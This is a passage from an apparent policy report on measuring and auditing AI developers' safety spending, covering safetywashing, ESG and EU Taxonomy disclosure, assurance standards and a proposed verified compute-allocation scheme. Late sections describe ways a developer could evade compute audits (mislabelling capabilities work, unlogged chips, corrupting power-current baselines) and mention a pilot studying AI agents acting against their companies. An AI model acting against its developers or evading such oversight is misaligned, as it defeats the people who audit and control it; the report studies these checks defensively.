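Much of this misreporting may be accidental. Keating and colleagues found it more often at small charities with less accounting expertise, and attributed it partly to a lack of skill. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Study Examines Causes Behind Reporting Errors on Federal Tax Returns*, a study by the Urban Institute and Indiana University found that charities sometimes hid fundraising costs on purpose, but just as often lacked the resources to track them. AI developers can afford good accountants, but they have no established accounting category for safety.

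People who sincerely believe in a cause can also misreport figures. UT Austin's *Manager Pay Level Drives Misreporting of Nonprofit Financial Performance* (2020) describes research finding that lower-paying nonprofits attract mission-focused managers who misreport to advance the mission and justify it by the income they have given up. A safety team's leader who believes that a higher published share will attract better researchers could reason similarly.

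### What AI developers are known to have done

There appears to be no documented case of an AI developer inflating a published safety share by relabelling. Few developers have published a share, and Anthropic left dual-purpose work out of its 6%, which lowered the figure. The evidence concerns related practices: benchmarks that reward capability, commitments that companies later changed, and reorganisations that make staff harder to count.

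In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used the term to mean presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety. They gave each of 26 chat models a capabilities score based on tests of areas such as mathematics and general knowledge, then checked whether models with higher scores also did better on standard safety tests, known as benchmarks.

Scores on many safety benchmarks correlate with general capabilities. For MT-Bench, which tests how well a model's answers match human preferences, the correlation was 78.7%. Capabilities tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so MT-Bench tracked capability at least as closely as a typical capabilities test did. A developer could therefore raise its MT-Bench score by training a larger model, then present the result as progress on alignment.

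The study shows that developers had this opportunity, but it doesn't show that any of them used it to mislead people. It measured test results rather than spending, but it casts doubt on counting all preference training as safety investment. Ren and colleagues recommended that new safety benchmarks publish their correlation with capabilities. Dean and Larsen's 2026 rule of counting dual-purpose compute as capabilities is similarly strict.

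Changes to commitments are better documented. In the case closest to relabelling, OpenAI widened its 20% promise from superintelligence research to safety efforts across the company. OpenAI has not published a figure under the wider definition, so outsiders cannot tell how much the change helped it.

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it tests models for severe risks. The company stopped tracking persuasion under the framework and said it would handle that risk by other means, such as usage rules. Anyone who counted only work under the framework as safety work would have stopped counting persuasion tests, whether or not OpenAI continued them. The company also said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

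A count of broken safety promises could improve after a company weakens its policy, because a company cannot break a promise it has withdrawn. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development near specified danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Axios notes that several reviewers share the institute's concerns about advanced AI.

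Reorganisations in the summer of 2026 made safety staff harder to count. OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice-president as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). The Financial Times then reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said the research leaders for each risk reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

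Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the two sides at least agree that senior staff in existing teams had taken responsibility for areas such as biological and cyber risk. Nobody appeared to have lost a job. If 30 specialists join a cyber team of 200, an outsider could count 0, 30 or 230 people as safety staff.

Google planned to move an AI responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to its global affairs organisation, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). A count of DeepMind's safety staff might fall by about 90, while a count for all of Google would stay the same. Neither count would show whether the team had lost independence or become worse at spotting risks in new models, as some employees worried it would.

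### Innocent reasons for a figure to change

People can honestly disagree about what counts as safety. Ren and colleagues describe such a dispute over alignment. One side argues that a powerful AI could misunderstand what people want, with catastrophic results. The other argues that people prefer smarter assistants, so training a model to please them mostly makes it more capable. Two careful accountants who disagreed about this could report 25% and 5% for the lab in the table. If the lab switched from one accountant to the other, its published share would change fivefold without any attempt to deceive.

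Safety work can also become more efficient. If a lab with 100 units of compute automates its tests, does the same safety research with 2 units instead of 5, and gives the other 3 to capabilities, its safety share falls from 5% to 2%. Rewarding a high share would punish that improvement and might tempt the lab to relabel other work as safety to hide the fall. The share can also rise without any attempt to manipulate it. If a better training method cuts the lab's other R&D from 95 units to 45 while safety stays at 5, safety's share doubles to 10%.

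### Telling relabelling from real growth

If the lab reports that its safety share has risen from 5% to 25%, the figure alone does not show what happened. A breakdown of the rest of its R&D compute would help:

| Units of R&D compute | First year | Second year, after relabelling | Second year, after real growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| Dual-purpose | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Other capabilities | 75 | 75 | 55 |

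The drop in dual-purpose work is the same kind of evidence that Chen and colleagues found in administrative expenses. They could compare hundreds of thousands of firms, though, and there are too few frontier AI developers for clusters around a threshold to show up. Outsiders would have to follow each developer over time and look for several signs:

- The share jumps when the definition changes. The company can settle the matter by recalculating earlier years under the new definition. If the old figure also becomes 25%, the safety work did not grow.
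- The share stays just above a target. A company that must reach 20% and reports 20.1% every quarter may be adjusting its categories to fit. It may also be managing its chips carefully to meet the target, which is what the target was for.
- The share hardly moves while the total changes a lot. Large training runs start and stop, so a safety share of exactly 10% through a year in which R&D compute doubles suggests that someone worked backwards from the percentage. A fixed quota for safety teams would produce the same pattern.
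- Safety compute rises but nothing else does. Real growth usually brings new job advertisements, hires, experiments or papers, sometimes after a delay. A fivefold rise in compute with the same staff and projects needs an explanation, such as a new method that uses far more computing power.
- R&D compute falls while payments to partners rise. The total may have moved outside the company's count. Adding the partners' compute back would show whether safety's share really increased.
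- The published weeks differ from the rest. If safety's share is 8% in reported weeks and 5% in the others, the company is either choosing its weeks or scheduling work around them.

None of these signs can show why a lab reclassified its work. A lab that discovers it has been undercounting its safety work for years will produce the same series of figures as one that relabels projects to impress a regulator. If the lab published a list of the reclassified projects with the reason for each change, outsiders could judge whether the new labels are reasonable.

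## What sustainability reporting shows about disclosure

For decades, companies have published figures on their pollution, working conditions and management, which investors group as environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. As with safety, most people favour good ESG performance but disagree about what it is. Researchers have had time to study how companies, raters and investors respond to the figures.

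### Why raters disagree

Many investors rely on ratings from agencies that score each company on a range of topics and combine the scores. More than 140 ESG raters operated worldwide in 2022, according to *Peer Groups Matter* (2026).

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the sustainability ratings that six leading agencies gave the same 924 companies in 2014. The correlation between two agencies' ratings averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation for credit ratings is 0.99. A company in one agency's top tenth could be rated below average by another.

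Berg and colleagues divided the disagreement into three parts:

- Scope: one agency rates lobbying and another ignores it.
- Measurement: both rate labour practices, but one looks at staff turnover and the other at court cases.
- Weight: both rate the same topics but give them different importance.

"Aggregate Confusion: The Divergence of ESG Ratings" sorted 709 indicators from ESG rating agencies into 64 categories. For each agency, it scored every company in the categories that the agency covered, then estimated the category weights that best reproduced the agency's overall ratings.

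An invented example shows how the calculation works. The scores are in standard deviations above or below the average company. Agency A gives a company +1 for labour practices, with a weight of 0.6, and +0.5 for lobbying, with a weight of 0.4. Agency B gives it −0.5 for labour practices, with a weight of 0.4, and ignores lobbying. A's overall rating is 0.8 and B's is −0.2, a gap of 1.0:

- Scope accounts for 0.2, the contribution of lobbying (0.5 × 0.4).
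- Measurement accounts for 0.75. The labour scores differ by 1.5, and both agencies get the same weight of 0.5 for this step.
- Weight accounts for the remaining 0.05.

Across all pairs of agencies, measurement contributed 56% of the disagreement, scope 38% and weight 6%. When Berg and colleagues used another method, scope contributed as much as measurement, and weight still contributed little.

The agencies disagreed even about simple facts. Their scores for whether a company had separate people as chair and chief executive correlated at only 0.59. Berg and colleagues also found a halo effect, in which an agency that scored a company well in one category tended to score it well in others. This effect explained about 15% of the variation in category scores, and AI safety scorecards could have the same problem.

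If people disagree about safety investment for reasons similar to those in sustainability reporting, agreeing on what to count and how to measure it would help more than a standard formula for combining staff, compute and policies. Analysts would need to agree, for example, on whether to include safeguard classifiers. Two analysts who both excluded them could still reach different estimates if one used chip records and the other asked managers.

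### When more disclosure brings more disagreement

Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi (2019), in *Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?*, found that firms that disclosed more received more divergent ESG ratings. Credit raters, by contrast, tend to agree more about companies that disclose more. The study covered 5,637 firms in 69 countries between 2004 and 2016, using ratings from three agencies on a scale of 0 to 100. It measured disagreement as the standard deviation of a firm's ratings for the same year.

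Large, complicated firms might both disclose more and be harder to judge. Christensen and colleagues therefore also looked at countries and stock exchanges that made ESG disclosure mandatory at different times. After the rules took effect, disagreement about the affected firms increased relative to other firms.

Raters seem to treat silence in similar ways. If one firm leaves out something important in its industry, raters assume it is doing badly, and if hardly any firm reports it, they assume average performance. But once a firm publishes a number, each rater has to decide for itself whether the number is good. When the software company Workday expanded its sustainability report from 54 to 98 pages, one of three agencies raised its environmental rating, another lowered it and the third left it unchanged.

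Some of the measured disagreement may come from agencies using the scale differently. Thomson Reuters' ratings were spread more than twice as widely as Sustainalytics', so the two could give quite different scores to a company that both considered excellent. Christensen and colleagues controlled for each firm's average rating, which should remove some of this effect.

When a company discloses nothing, agreement among raters also doesn't show that they are right, because they may all be making the same wrong guess. Before Anthropic published its estimate that 6% of its R&D compute went to safety, outsiders could only guess at the share. They can now argue about whether 6% is too low and whether the definition was too strict, and that disagreement is more informative than a shared guess.

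In a later summary of their research, Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi report that raters disagree less about inputs, such as whether a company has a diversity policy, than about outcomes, such as the percentage of employees who are women. They worry that raters will therefore focus on inputs, even though a policy may achieve nothing.

A rating that rewards targets would make greenwashing easier, which means making a company look more environmentally responsible than it is. Bams and Kroft (2023) point out that promising to improve is easier than improving, since a promise mostly takes an ambitious report and keeping it takes real changes. Such a rating would have given OpenAI credit in 2023 for promising its safety teams a fifth of its secured compute, whatever they later received. The compute a safety team has used is better evidence than a target, though it is still an input rather than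 a result.

### Mine safety records

Disclosure can also change what companies do. The US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made publicly traded mine owners include injuries and safety citations in their financial reports. They also had to file separately with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) whenever they received an "imminent danger order", which signals a particularly serious breach. The government's mine safety agency already published these records on its website, so the law only put them where investors would see them.

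Hans Christensen and three colleagues compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners did not have to report to the SEC. According to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, the new reports led to about 11% fewer citations and 13% fewer injuries, but also to a 0.9% fall in productivity. Companies might have failed to record some injuries, but that would not explain the fall in citations, which government inspectors issue. Woody, in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, notes that the study counted citations per hour of inspection, so fewer inspections would not explain that fall either.

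Investors seem to have caused much of the change. When a company disclosed a danger order in an SEC filing, mutual funds reduced their holdings by more than twice as much as when the order appeared only on the agency's website.

Disclosure has not always worked. Publishing executive pay does not seem to have done much to restrain it, according to *ESG*, an article by George Serafeim on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Being publicly traded may also make mines more dangerous. Gilje and Wittry, in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, found that safety at US coal mines became much worse under publicly traded owners, mainly at mines where productivity rose most. Both mining results could be right if stock market pressure makes mines less safe and the filings partly offset that effect.

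The mining study supports publishing AI incidents more than publishing safety shares. Injuries and danger orders are bad news for any investor, whereas investors may see a high safety share as a cost. If they sold stock in developers that spent heavily on safety, disclosure could reduce safety investment. Woody also objects that the mining rule covers only companies registered with the SEC. A similar rule for AI would miss developers that stay private.

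### The EU's percentages for sustainable business

The EU Taxonomy is a legal list of economic activities that can count as environmentally sustainable. Companies covered by the rules must report what share of their turnover, capital expenditure (investment in assets) and operating expenditure (certain day-to-day costs) is sustainable. These percentages are the closest existing equivalent to a safety share.

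Each percentage has two stages, which EY's *EU Taxonomy Barometer 2025* (2026) explains. An activity is "eligible" if it is on the list. It is "aligned" only if it also meets three conditions:

- It contributes substantially to at least one of six environmental objectives, such as limiting climate change.
- It does no significant harm to the other five.
- The company follows minimum safeguards on matters such as human rights.

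A car factory may therefore be eligible without being aligned. EY examined the 2024 figures of 332 non-financial companies. *The EU Taxonomy's uptake on the ground* (European Commission, 2025) gives figures for a larger group.

| 2024 | Eligible (EY) | Aligned (EY) | Companies with nothing aligned (EY) | Aligned (Commission) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turnover | 36% | 10% | 51% | 11.2% |
| Capital expenditure | 46% | 16% | 43% | 22.7% |
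| Operating expenditure | 36% | 12% | 55% | 15.3% |

The two sets of aligned figures differ partly because EY gives every company equal weight, including those with nothing eligible. The Commission leaves those companies out, which raises its percentages.

In the Commission's table, the aligned share of investment depends heavily on the denominator. Companies reported €273bn of aligned capital expenditure for 2024. That was 31% of capital expenditure at the 659 companies with some aligned investment, 22.7% at the 1,303 with some eligible investment, and 6.6% of all investment in the EU. The €273bn also includes companies in Norway, Switzerland and the UK, so the 6.6% may divide investment from a wider area by investment in the EU alone.

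A single company's percentage can mislead in the same way. VINCI's *EU Taxonomy reporting tables* show that the French construction group's aligned share of capital expenditure rose from 12% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, while the aligned amount rose by only 46%, from €1.35bn to €1.98bn. These figures imply that total capital expenditure fell from about €11bn to €6bn. If the total had stayed the same, the 2025 share would have been about 18%. Readers can work this out because the tables give amounts in euros as well as percentages.

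Half of the companies EY studied reported no aligned turnover, and ISS-Corporate's *What the EU Taxonomy Is Revealing About Corporate Transition Readiness* found much the same among nearly 1,700 companies. A zero can mean that a company does none of the listed activities, that its activities fail the tests, or that it couldn't document that they pass. EY found that some companies reported cautiously because they had trouble collecting the evidence. It also found companies interpreting the rules differently, despite official guidance, and collecting data manually. KPMG's *Between regulation and reality* (2025) found that individual companies' disclosures had become fairly consistent from year to year but still differed greatly between companies.

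An official definition of safety investment would probably have similar results. A strict standard of proof would discourage developers from relabelling other work as safety, but it would also understate the investment of a developer that did the work and kept poor records.

### What outside assurance adds

Assurance is a written conclusion by an independent party on whether a report meets stated criteria. For reasonable assurance, as in a financial audit, the provider gathers enough evidence to conclude that the report is correct in all important respects. For limited assurance, the provider does less work and usually reports only that it found no sign of a serious error.

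Research on whether assurance improves sustainability reports is mixed. *Evidence of Assurance Enhancing the Quality of Voluntary Environmental Disclosures* (Moroney, Windsor and Aw, 2012) found that Australian companies with assurance published better environmental information than those without it. *Corporate Social Responsibility Assurance and Reporting Quality* (Ballou et al., 2018) found that companies with assurance were more likely to correct earlier figures, which suggests that assurance providers catch errors. But *CSR Reporting Practices and the Quality of Disclosure* (Michelon, Pilonato and Ricceri, 2015) found no general link between assurance and better disclosure at UK companies.

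Companies in these studies generally chose whether to pay for assurance. Those with good records may have been more willing to be checked, in which case their reports would have been better even without assurance.

The EU has since made assurance compulsory for many companies. In EY's sample, 86% had assurance on their Taxonomy figures for 2024, but only six companies had reasonable assurance. EY says the requirement exposed large gaps in companies' audit trails, the records that let a checker trace a published figure back to its source. EY sells assurance, so it has an interest in finding such gaps, but the finding is plausible because many companies had only recently begun to calculate these figures.

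About 12% of the companies revised a figure from the previous year, fewer than a year earlier. EY takes the fall as a sign of better accuracy. It could also mean that fewer errors were found, so a low number of corrections does not by itself show that the figures are right.

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, which writes the auditing standards used in many countries, issued a global standard for assuring sustainability reports, ISSA 5000, in November 2024. It applies to reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, though providers can adopt it earlier. Accountants and other providers can use it for limited or reasonable assurance on any sustainability topic.

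ISSA 5000 requires the assurance provider to consider whether the reporting criteria are suitable, including whether they are complete, neutral and clear enough to apply consistently. The standard does not define what counts as sustainable, so a provider can confirm that a company followed its stated rules even when readers disagree with those rules.

### The EU's cutbacks

The EU has recently reduced its sustainability reporting requirements. Its main reporting law, the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, previously covered companies that met two of three tests: a balance sheet of €25m, turnover of €50m and 250 employees, according to Eubelius' *Omnibus I package* (2026). Under a directive that took effect on 18 March 2026, EU companies are covered only if they have more than 1,000 employees and more than €450m in turnover, according to Linklaters' *EU Omnibus I Directive published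 in the Official Journal of the EU* (2026).

The new directive keeps limited assurance compulsory but drops the planned move to reasonable assurance, according to Arthur Cox's *Omnibus I Directive published* (2026). The directive also removes the plan for separate standards for each industry. The Commission has until 1 July 2027 to adopt a standard for limited assurance, according to Accountancy Europe's *Omnibus explained* (2026).

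The Taxonomy has become simpler too. A separate act adopted in July 2025 cut the data points in the reporting templates by 64%, according to EY. The new rules apply to reports for 2025, although companies could use the old ones for one more year (Daato's *Sustainability update EU Taxonomy amendments published*). Companies no longer have to assess activities that together make up less than 10% of the relevant total, though Tracenable's *EU Taxonomy 2026* notes that they must still show the amount they did not assess. They can also skip assessing operating expenditure if it isn't material to their business, and VINCI marked all €3.3bn of its 2025 operating expenditure as not assessed.

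A similar threshold would work poorly for safety investment. Under a 10% rule, Anthropic could have left its 6% for safety research unassessed. Skipping small categories is reasonable when the aim is to describe a company's main business, but readers assessing safety investment often want to know how small it is.

### How far the comparison holds

Safety research has no unit like the tonne of carbon dioxide, which is the same at every company. Chip-hours measure how much compute a project used but not whether it was for safety. The EU Taxonomy is a better guide than carbon accounting because euros, like chip-hours, are easy to count but hard to classify. The law that created the Taxonomy took effect in July 2020, and the EU was still revising the criteria in 2026. Safety research changes faster than most of the industries the Taxonomy covers, so a definition that took as long to settle could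 be out of date by the time developers used it.

Some of this research would be hard to repeat for AI because there are so few frontier developers. The mining study covered 151 publicly traded owners and had other mines for comparison. If five AI developers published safety shares and their incidents fell, nobody could separate the effect of disclosure from everything else that changed. But with so few developers, officials could compare every developer's list of projects and question differences in classification, which would take far too long for the thousands of companies that publish ESG reports.

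AI developers can also argue that details of their safety work would help attackers or foreign governments. Companies in other industries make similar arguments about commercial secrets. DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive* (2026) reports that the EU's new directive expands their rights to withhold information. One possible compromise follows the Taxonomy's treatment of unassessed activities. A developer could keep a project's description secret but include its compute in a line for withheld projects, so that readers would know how much compute those projects used.

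ESG research offers less support for a single official safety score than for standardised disclosure. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising ESG ratings because this would lock in an imperfect measure that companies could learn to manipulate. In a summary of *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg (2025) favours standardising what companies disclose while leaving raters free to interpret it.

AI developers could publish separate amounts for dual-purpose work and safety research, much as the Taxonomy separates eligible from aligned activities. Readers could then include or exclude dual-purpose work when they calculate the safety share.

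## Why safety spending is unaudited and what assurance would require

Outside firms audit the accounts of the largest AI developers, and similar firms check figures outside the accounts in sustainability reporting. But no AI developer appears to have published a safety share that an outside party has checked.

### What a financial audit covers

US accounting rules require a company to disclose its total R&D expense for each period, but not what the research was for. An AI developer can therefore report a single total for safety and capabilities research. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission often ask drug developers to break down their R&D spending by product, so they would have a precedent for asking an AI developer to report safety spending separately.

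An auditor's opinion covers only the financial statements and their notes. In an annual report, the auditor must also read the description of the business, the list of risks and anything the company writes about its mission, and consider whether they conflict with the accounts, but does not have to verify these sections.

Before a share offering, the banks selling the shares usually ask the auditor for a "comfort letter" about particular figures in the prospectus. US auditing standards generally limit these letters to amounts from records under the company's financial controls. The standards list the number of employees as an example of what an auditor should normally not comment on. A count of safety staff or chip-hours would probably be excluded for the same reason.

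Even when auditors check a company's accounts, they have little reason to test how it divides R&D between safety and capabilities. They look for errors that would matter to someone relying on the financial statements. If a developer describes $200m of capabilities research as safety research, no line in those statements changes, including total R&D and profit or loss.

The SEC does not provide the missing assurance about safety spending. The cover of Anthropic's S-1 carries the standard warning that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus, and that telling investors otherwise is a crime.

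Until 2026 most of the leading developers were also private. A private company may pay for an audit to satisfy its investors, but it doesn't have to publish the accounts. Google and Meta were exceptions, but their accounts cover much more than AI.

A developer that wanted an audited figure for its safety spending would have trouble getting one. An auditor has to compare the figure with stated criteria, and developers have not agreed on any for safety work. Judging whether a given experiment is safety research also takes knowledge of machine learning, and many of the people who have it work for a developer, used to work for one or might want to. Accounting firms have strict independence rules but few staff who could make that judgement.

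### Newer rules on segments and expenses

Two recent changes to US accounting rules give investors more detail about spending, but neither is likely to reveal safety investment.

In 2023 the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets US accounting rules, told public companies to disclose significant expenses for each business segment. The rule covers expenses that a company regularly reports to its chief decision-maker, usually the chief executive, as part of the segment's results. It also applies to companies with only one segment. If a chief executive regularly received a significant safety spending figure as part of those results, the company would have to publish it. The company would not have to do so if the chief executive saw only totals for compute and pay. The rule therefore gives a company that wants to keep its safety spending private a small reason to leave it out of regular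 management reports.

Under a 2024 rule, companies' annual reports from 2027 onwards will have to break down each main expense line into categories that include employee pay and depreciation. This will help outsiders estimate staff costs when they reconstruct a developer's budget. If a developer reports $3bn of pay within R&D and has 2,000 R&D staff, an outsider can calculate an average cost of $1.5m each, instead of assuming $1m to $2m. Rented compute has no category of its own, so it will probably appear in a remainder that the company describes in words. None of the categories show what the company used its purchases for.

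### Legal liability for voluntary claims

A developer that volunteers a safety figure in its S-1 takes a legal risk. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue if the S-1, when it took effect, misstated a fact important to investors or left out one that readers needed to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Directors and the banks selling the shares can also be liable, unless they show that they made reasonable checks. Auditors are liable only for the parts they audited.

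Investors suing over a statement in a blog post or interview usually have to rely on the SEC's Rule 10b-5. They must show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

In both cases the false statement has to be important enough to affect a reasonable investor's decision. A developer could argue that investors don't care whether safety research takes 6% or 3% of R&D compute. That argument would be weaker for a company that tells investors its reputation for safety attracts customers.

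The wording of a spending claim also affects how easily it can be challenged. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement isn't false merely because it turns out to be wrong, but can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about how it reached the opinion. "We believe we invest heavily in safety" would be hard to challenge, while "We estimate that safety research uses 20% of our compute" would be easier to challenge if the company had counted ordinary product testing without saying so.

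A developer usually takes little legal risk by not disclosing its safety spending. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court decided that investors can't sue over pure silence under the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements. Section 11 does let investors sue when a company omits facts that the law requires it to disclose, but no rule requires a safety spending figure. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a developer to leave the figure out of its S-1, or to keep any claim about it vague.

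### What an assurance engagement needs

Accountants already give assurance on many things besides accounts, including greenhouse gas emissions and the security of computer systems. Whatever the subject, the engagement needs five things:

- A responsible party, meaning someone at the company who answers for the figure.
- Suitable criteria, meaning written rules complete and clear enough that two competent people would apply them in much the same way.
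- Access to evidence, including evidence that the company would prefer not to show.
- Independence, so that the checker loses nothing by reporting bad news.
- A written conclusion that tells readers what the checker examined and how sure they can be.

The table applies each requirement to the three measures of safety investment. The last row gives the strongest conclusion that seems realistic in the next few years.

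| | Money | Staff | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible party | The finance chief, who already answers for the accounts | The head of personnel, relying on team leaders | The executive who allocates chips |
| Criteria | Rules exist for recording pay and compute costs, but not for what counts as safety | Needs a rule for part-time safety work and for misuse, policy and security teams | Needs rules for dual-purpose work, safeguard classifiers, idle chips and different types of chip |
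| Evidence | Ledgers, payroll, cloud invoices | Payroll, organisation charts, interviews | Workload logs, cloud invoices, project files |
| Independent checker | An audit firm with technical advisers | An audit firm with technical advisers | Technical evaluators with help from an audit firm |
| Realistic conclusion | Reasonable assurance on totals, limited assurance on the safety part | Reasonable assurance on who belongs to each team, limited assurance on how they spend their time | Limited assurance |

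Staff would be the easiest place to start an audit. A developer could list the members of its safety teams on a given date, and an auditor could match the list to the payroll and interview a sample of the people on it. It would be much harder to check how much safety work people on other teams do, because few researchers keep timesheets.

Most safety spending is pay and compute, so a dollar figure can't be more reliable than the staff and compute figures behind it. Companies keep better records of compute than of staff time, because they need to know which jobs are running on their chips, but it is hard to decide what each job was for.

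Accountants also offer a more limited service called agreed-upon procedures, which doesn't require settled criteria for safety. They carry out specified steps and report the results without an overall conclusion. For example, an accountant could recalculate Anthropic's 6% from its logs and compare 30 project files with the company's labels. If 27 matched, the accountant would report that number, and readers would decide whether it was good enough. A developer could commission this work now, although it falls short of assurance.

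### Verified compute allocation disclosures

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, proposed the most developed plan for checking compute, called verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD). Lifland made the case for it on 10 November 2026, and Dean and Larsen published a detailed method a week later.

The group wants to slow the development of more capable AI, and measuring safety investment is only a by-product. For that purpose, Lifland considers public disclosure desirable but less necessary than verification, since an auditor could confirm that a company was keeping to a limit without publishing its figures. But people outside the company need published figures to know its safety share.

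Dean and Larsen's method has five stages:

1. The company logs every job that runs on its chips.
2. It converts the chip-hours to a common unit and classifies the jobs, using both AI and people.
3. It estimates how much compute was idle.
4. It publishes the totals.
5. An outside auditor checks them.

The log would contain different details for each kind of work:

| Kind of work | What the log would record, besides the type of chip and the time |
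|---|---|
| R&D | The owner, the code and datasets, and any other jobs or AI agents that the job started |
| Serving customers | The customer's account, the model, the amount of text processed, and whether the company trains on the results |
| Internal use of models | The account, the model, the amount of text processed, and any AI R&D jobs launched |
| Monitoring | The owner, the model, the amount of text processed, and the jobs it monitors |

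The links between jobs would let an auditor compare records. For example, if a company says a job monitors its coding agents, the log should show which agents it monitors. The log would also hold transcripts of what the models read and wrote, except those of customers whose data the company has agreed not to keep.

The published totals might look like this hypothetical example from Dean and Larsen:

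| Use | Share of all compute |
|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% |
| Serving customers, not used for training | 19% |
| Serving customers, with results that feed into training | 2% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

Dean and Larsen count the 2% separately because a company can improve its next model by training on what customers do with the current one. Adding it to capabilities R&D gives 66%. Including a line for idle chips lets the uses add up to the whole stock. Without that line, a company could explain any gap between the chips it owns and the work it reports by saying some were idle.

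Each report would also include the ratios used to convert between chips, an estimate of the error, and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would describe perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random with each project's chance of selection proportional to the compute it used.

Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the figures through a channel that carries penalties for false reports. They suggest starting with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires from large developers. The law allows fines of up to $1m per violation, about what Anthropic spent on compute every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. They would therefore move the figures as soon as possible into financial disclosures, or into a report that regulators require and can back with serious penalties.

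According to Lifland, an auditor has to confirm that the company used the logged compute as it claims and that it has no compute outside the log. These checks correspond to the method's two main weak points: a company might label capabilities work as something else, or do it on chips that the auditor never sees. Dean and Larsen recommend that each report explicitly deny both practices, so that a company engaged in either would have to make a specific false statement.

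### Whether anyone could verify a small share

Dean and Larsen think their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that extra auditing measures could keep the error to about 6% despite those incentives.

If this means 6% of all compute, the possible error is larger than the 4% that goes to non-capabilities R&D in Dean and Larsen's example. A reported 4% could then be anything from zero to 10%, and a reported 8% could be as low as 2%. Dean and Larsen mainly worry about capabilities work being reported as something else, so the true share would more likely be lower than reported.

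The same error would matter little for their purpose. Their plan would cut capabilities R&D from 64% of compute to 19%. If a company hid capabilities R&D that used another 6% of compute, the true figure would be 25%, and the slowdown would still be obvious.

A safety share can be checked more precisely than this comparison suggests, because an auditor wouldn't have to find everything a company might be hiding. To confirm that *at least* 4% of compute went to non-capabilities research, the auditor can start with the projects the company lists as such and check that they are genuine. Secret capabilities work elsewhere would lower the share only by increasing total compute. If a company left out chips equal to 6% of its declared compute, a 4% share would fall to 3.8%.

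Misclassification is the more serious problem for a safety share, but an auditor can use random sampling to bound its extent. Suppose the auditor examines 30 projects from the safety category, chosen with probability proportional to compute, and finds all of them properly labelled. The auditor can then be 95% confident that at least 90% of the category's compute is properly labelled. At that confidence level, if the company reported a safety share of 4%, the true share would be at least 3.6%.

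That would confirm how much research had little effect on capabilities, but not how much of it was about safety, because Westover and Sheffield's version of this category can include narrow product development. If 18 of the 30 projects were safety research, the best estimate of safety's share would be 2.4% of all compute, with a 95% confidence range of 1.6% to 3.1%. Sampling 300 projects and finding the same proportion would narrow the range to between 2.2% and 2.6%. Thirty descriptions can expose widespread mislabelling but give only a rough estimate of safety's share. The auditor should draw the sample, since a company could choose its most convincing projects.

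These calculations assume that the auditor can recognise safety research. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that a regulator would find this very difficult, because companies know much more about their research than the regulator does, and most of that research probably mixes safety with capabilities. A larger sample doesn't help if two auditors would classify the same project differently.

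The article suggests requiring companies to publish the work, so that auditors don't have to judge its purpose. A developer would have to devote a minimum share of its compute to research whose code and results it releases, with limited exceptions. The auditor would mostly have to check that the company had published the work, which is easier. The developer could still use that compute for capabilities research, but it would pay the full cost and share the benefits with its competitors. The AI Futures Project would start with a minimum of about 5%, low enough to do little harm even if companies spent all of it on capabilities, and raise it to perhaps 25% if the results were good.

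If a rule counted only published research, researchers might avoid testing their ideas on the company's best models, since they could then have to reveal how those models work. The rule would also leave out safety research that is too dangerous to publish, such as detailed studies of how to defeat a safeguard, unless an auditor approved an exception. It would work better as a minimum than as a measure of everything a company does for safety.

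Measuring the electric current flowing to a chip can help distinguish training from permitted activity such as serving customers, but it doesn't show whether the training was for safety. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used this method to detect at least 99.9% of the periods when a chip was secretly training a model. The method could fail without warning if the operator corrupted the initial recordings of permitted work.

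An auditor could verify a minimum amount of narrowly defined safety research, even if that research used only a few per cent of compute. Nobody could give the same assurance about a broadly defined safety share, because that share would depend mostly on how much dual-purpose work the criteria allowed.

### How outside access has worked so far

Outside evaluators have started to examine developers' internal records, but mostly to assess risks rather than resources. Their experience shows what an auditor of safety investment could expect.

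In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to study the risk that AI agents working inside these companies would act against them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. If a safety share came with a similar statement, readers would know whether secrecy had affected the result.

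In May, METR published a review of Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating R&D. METR found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion. It released both its original review and an updated one, and explained the differences.

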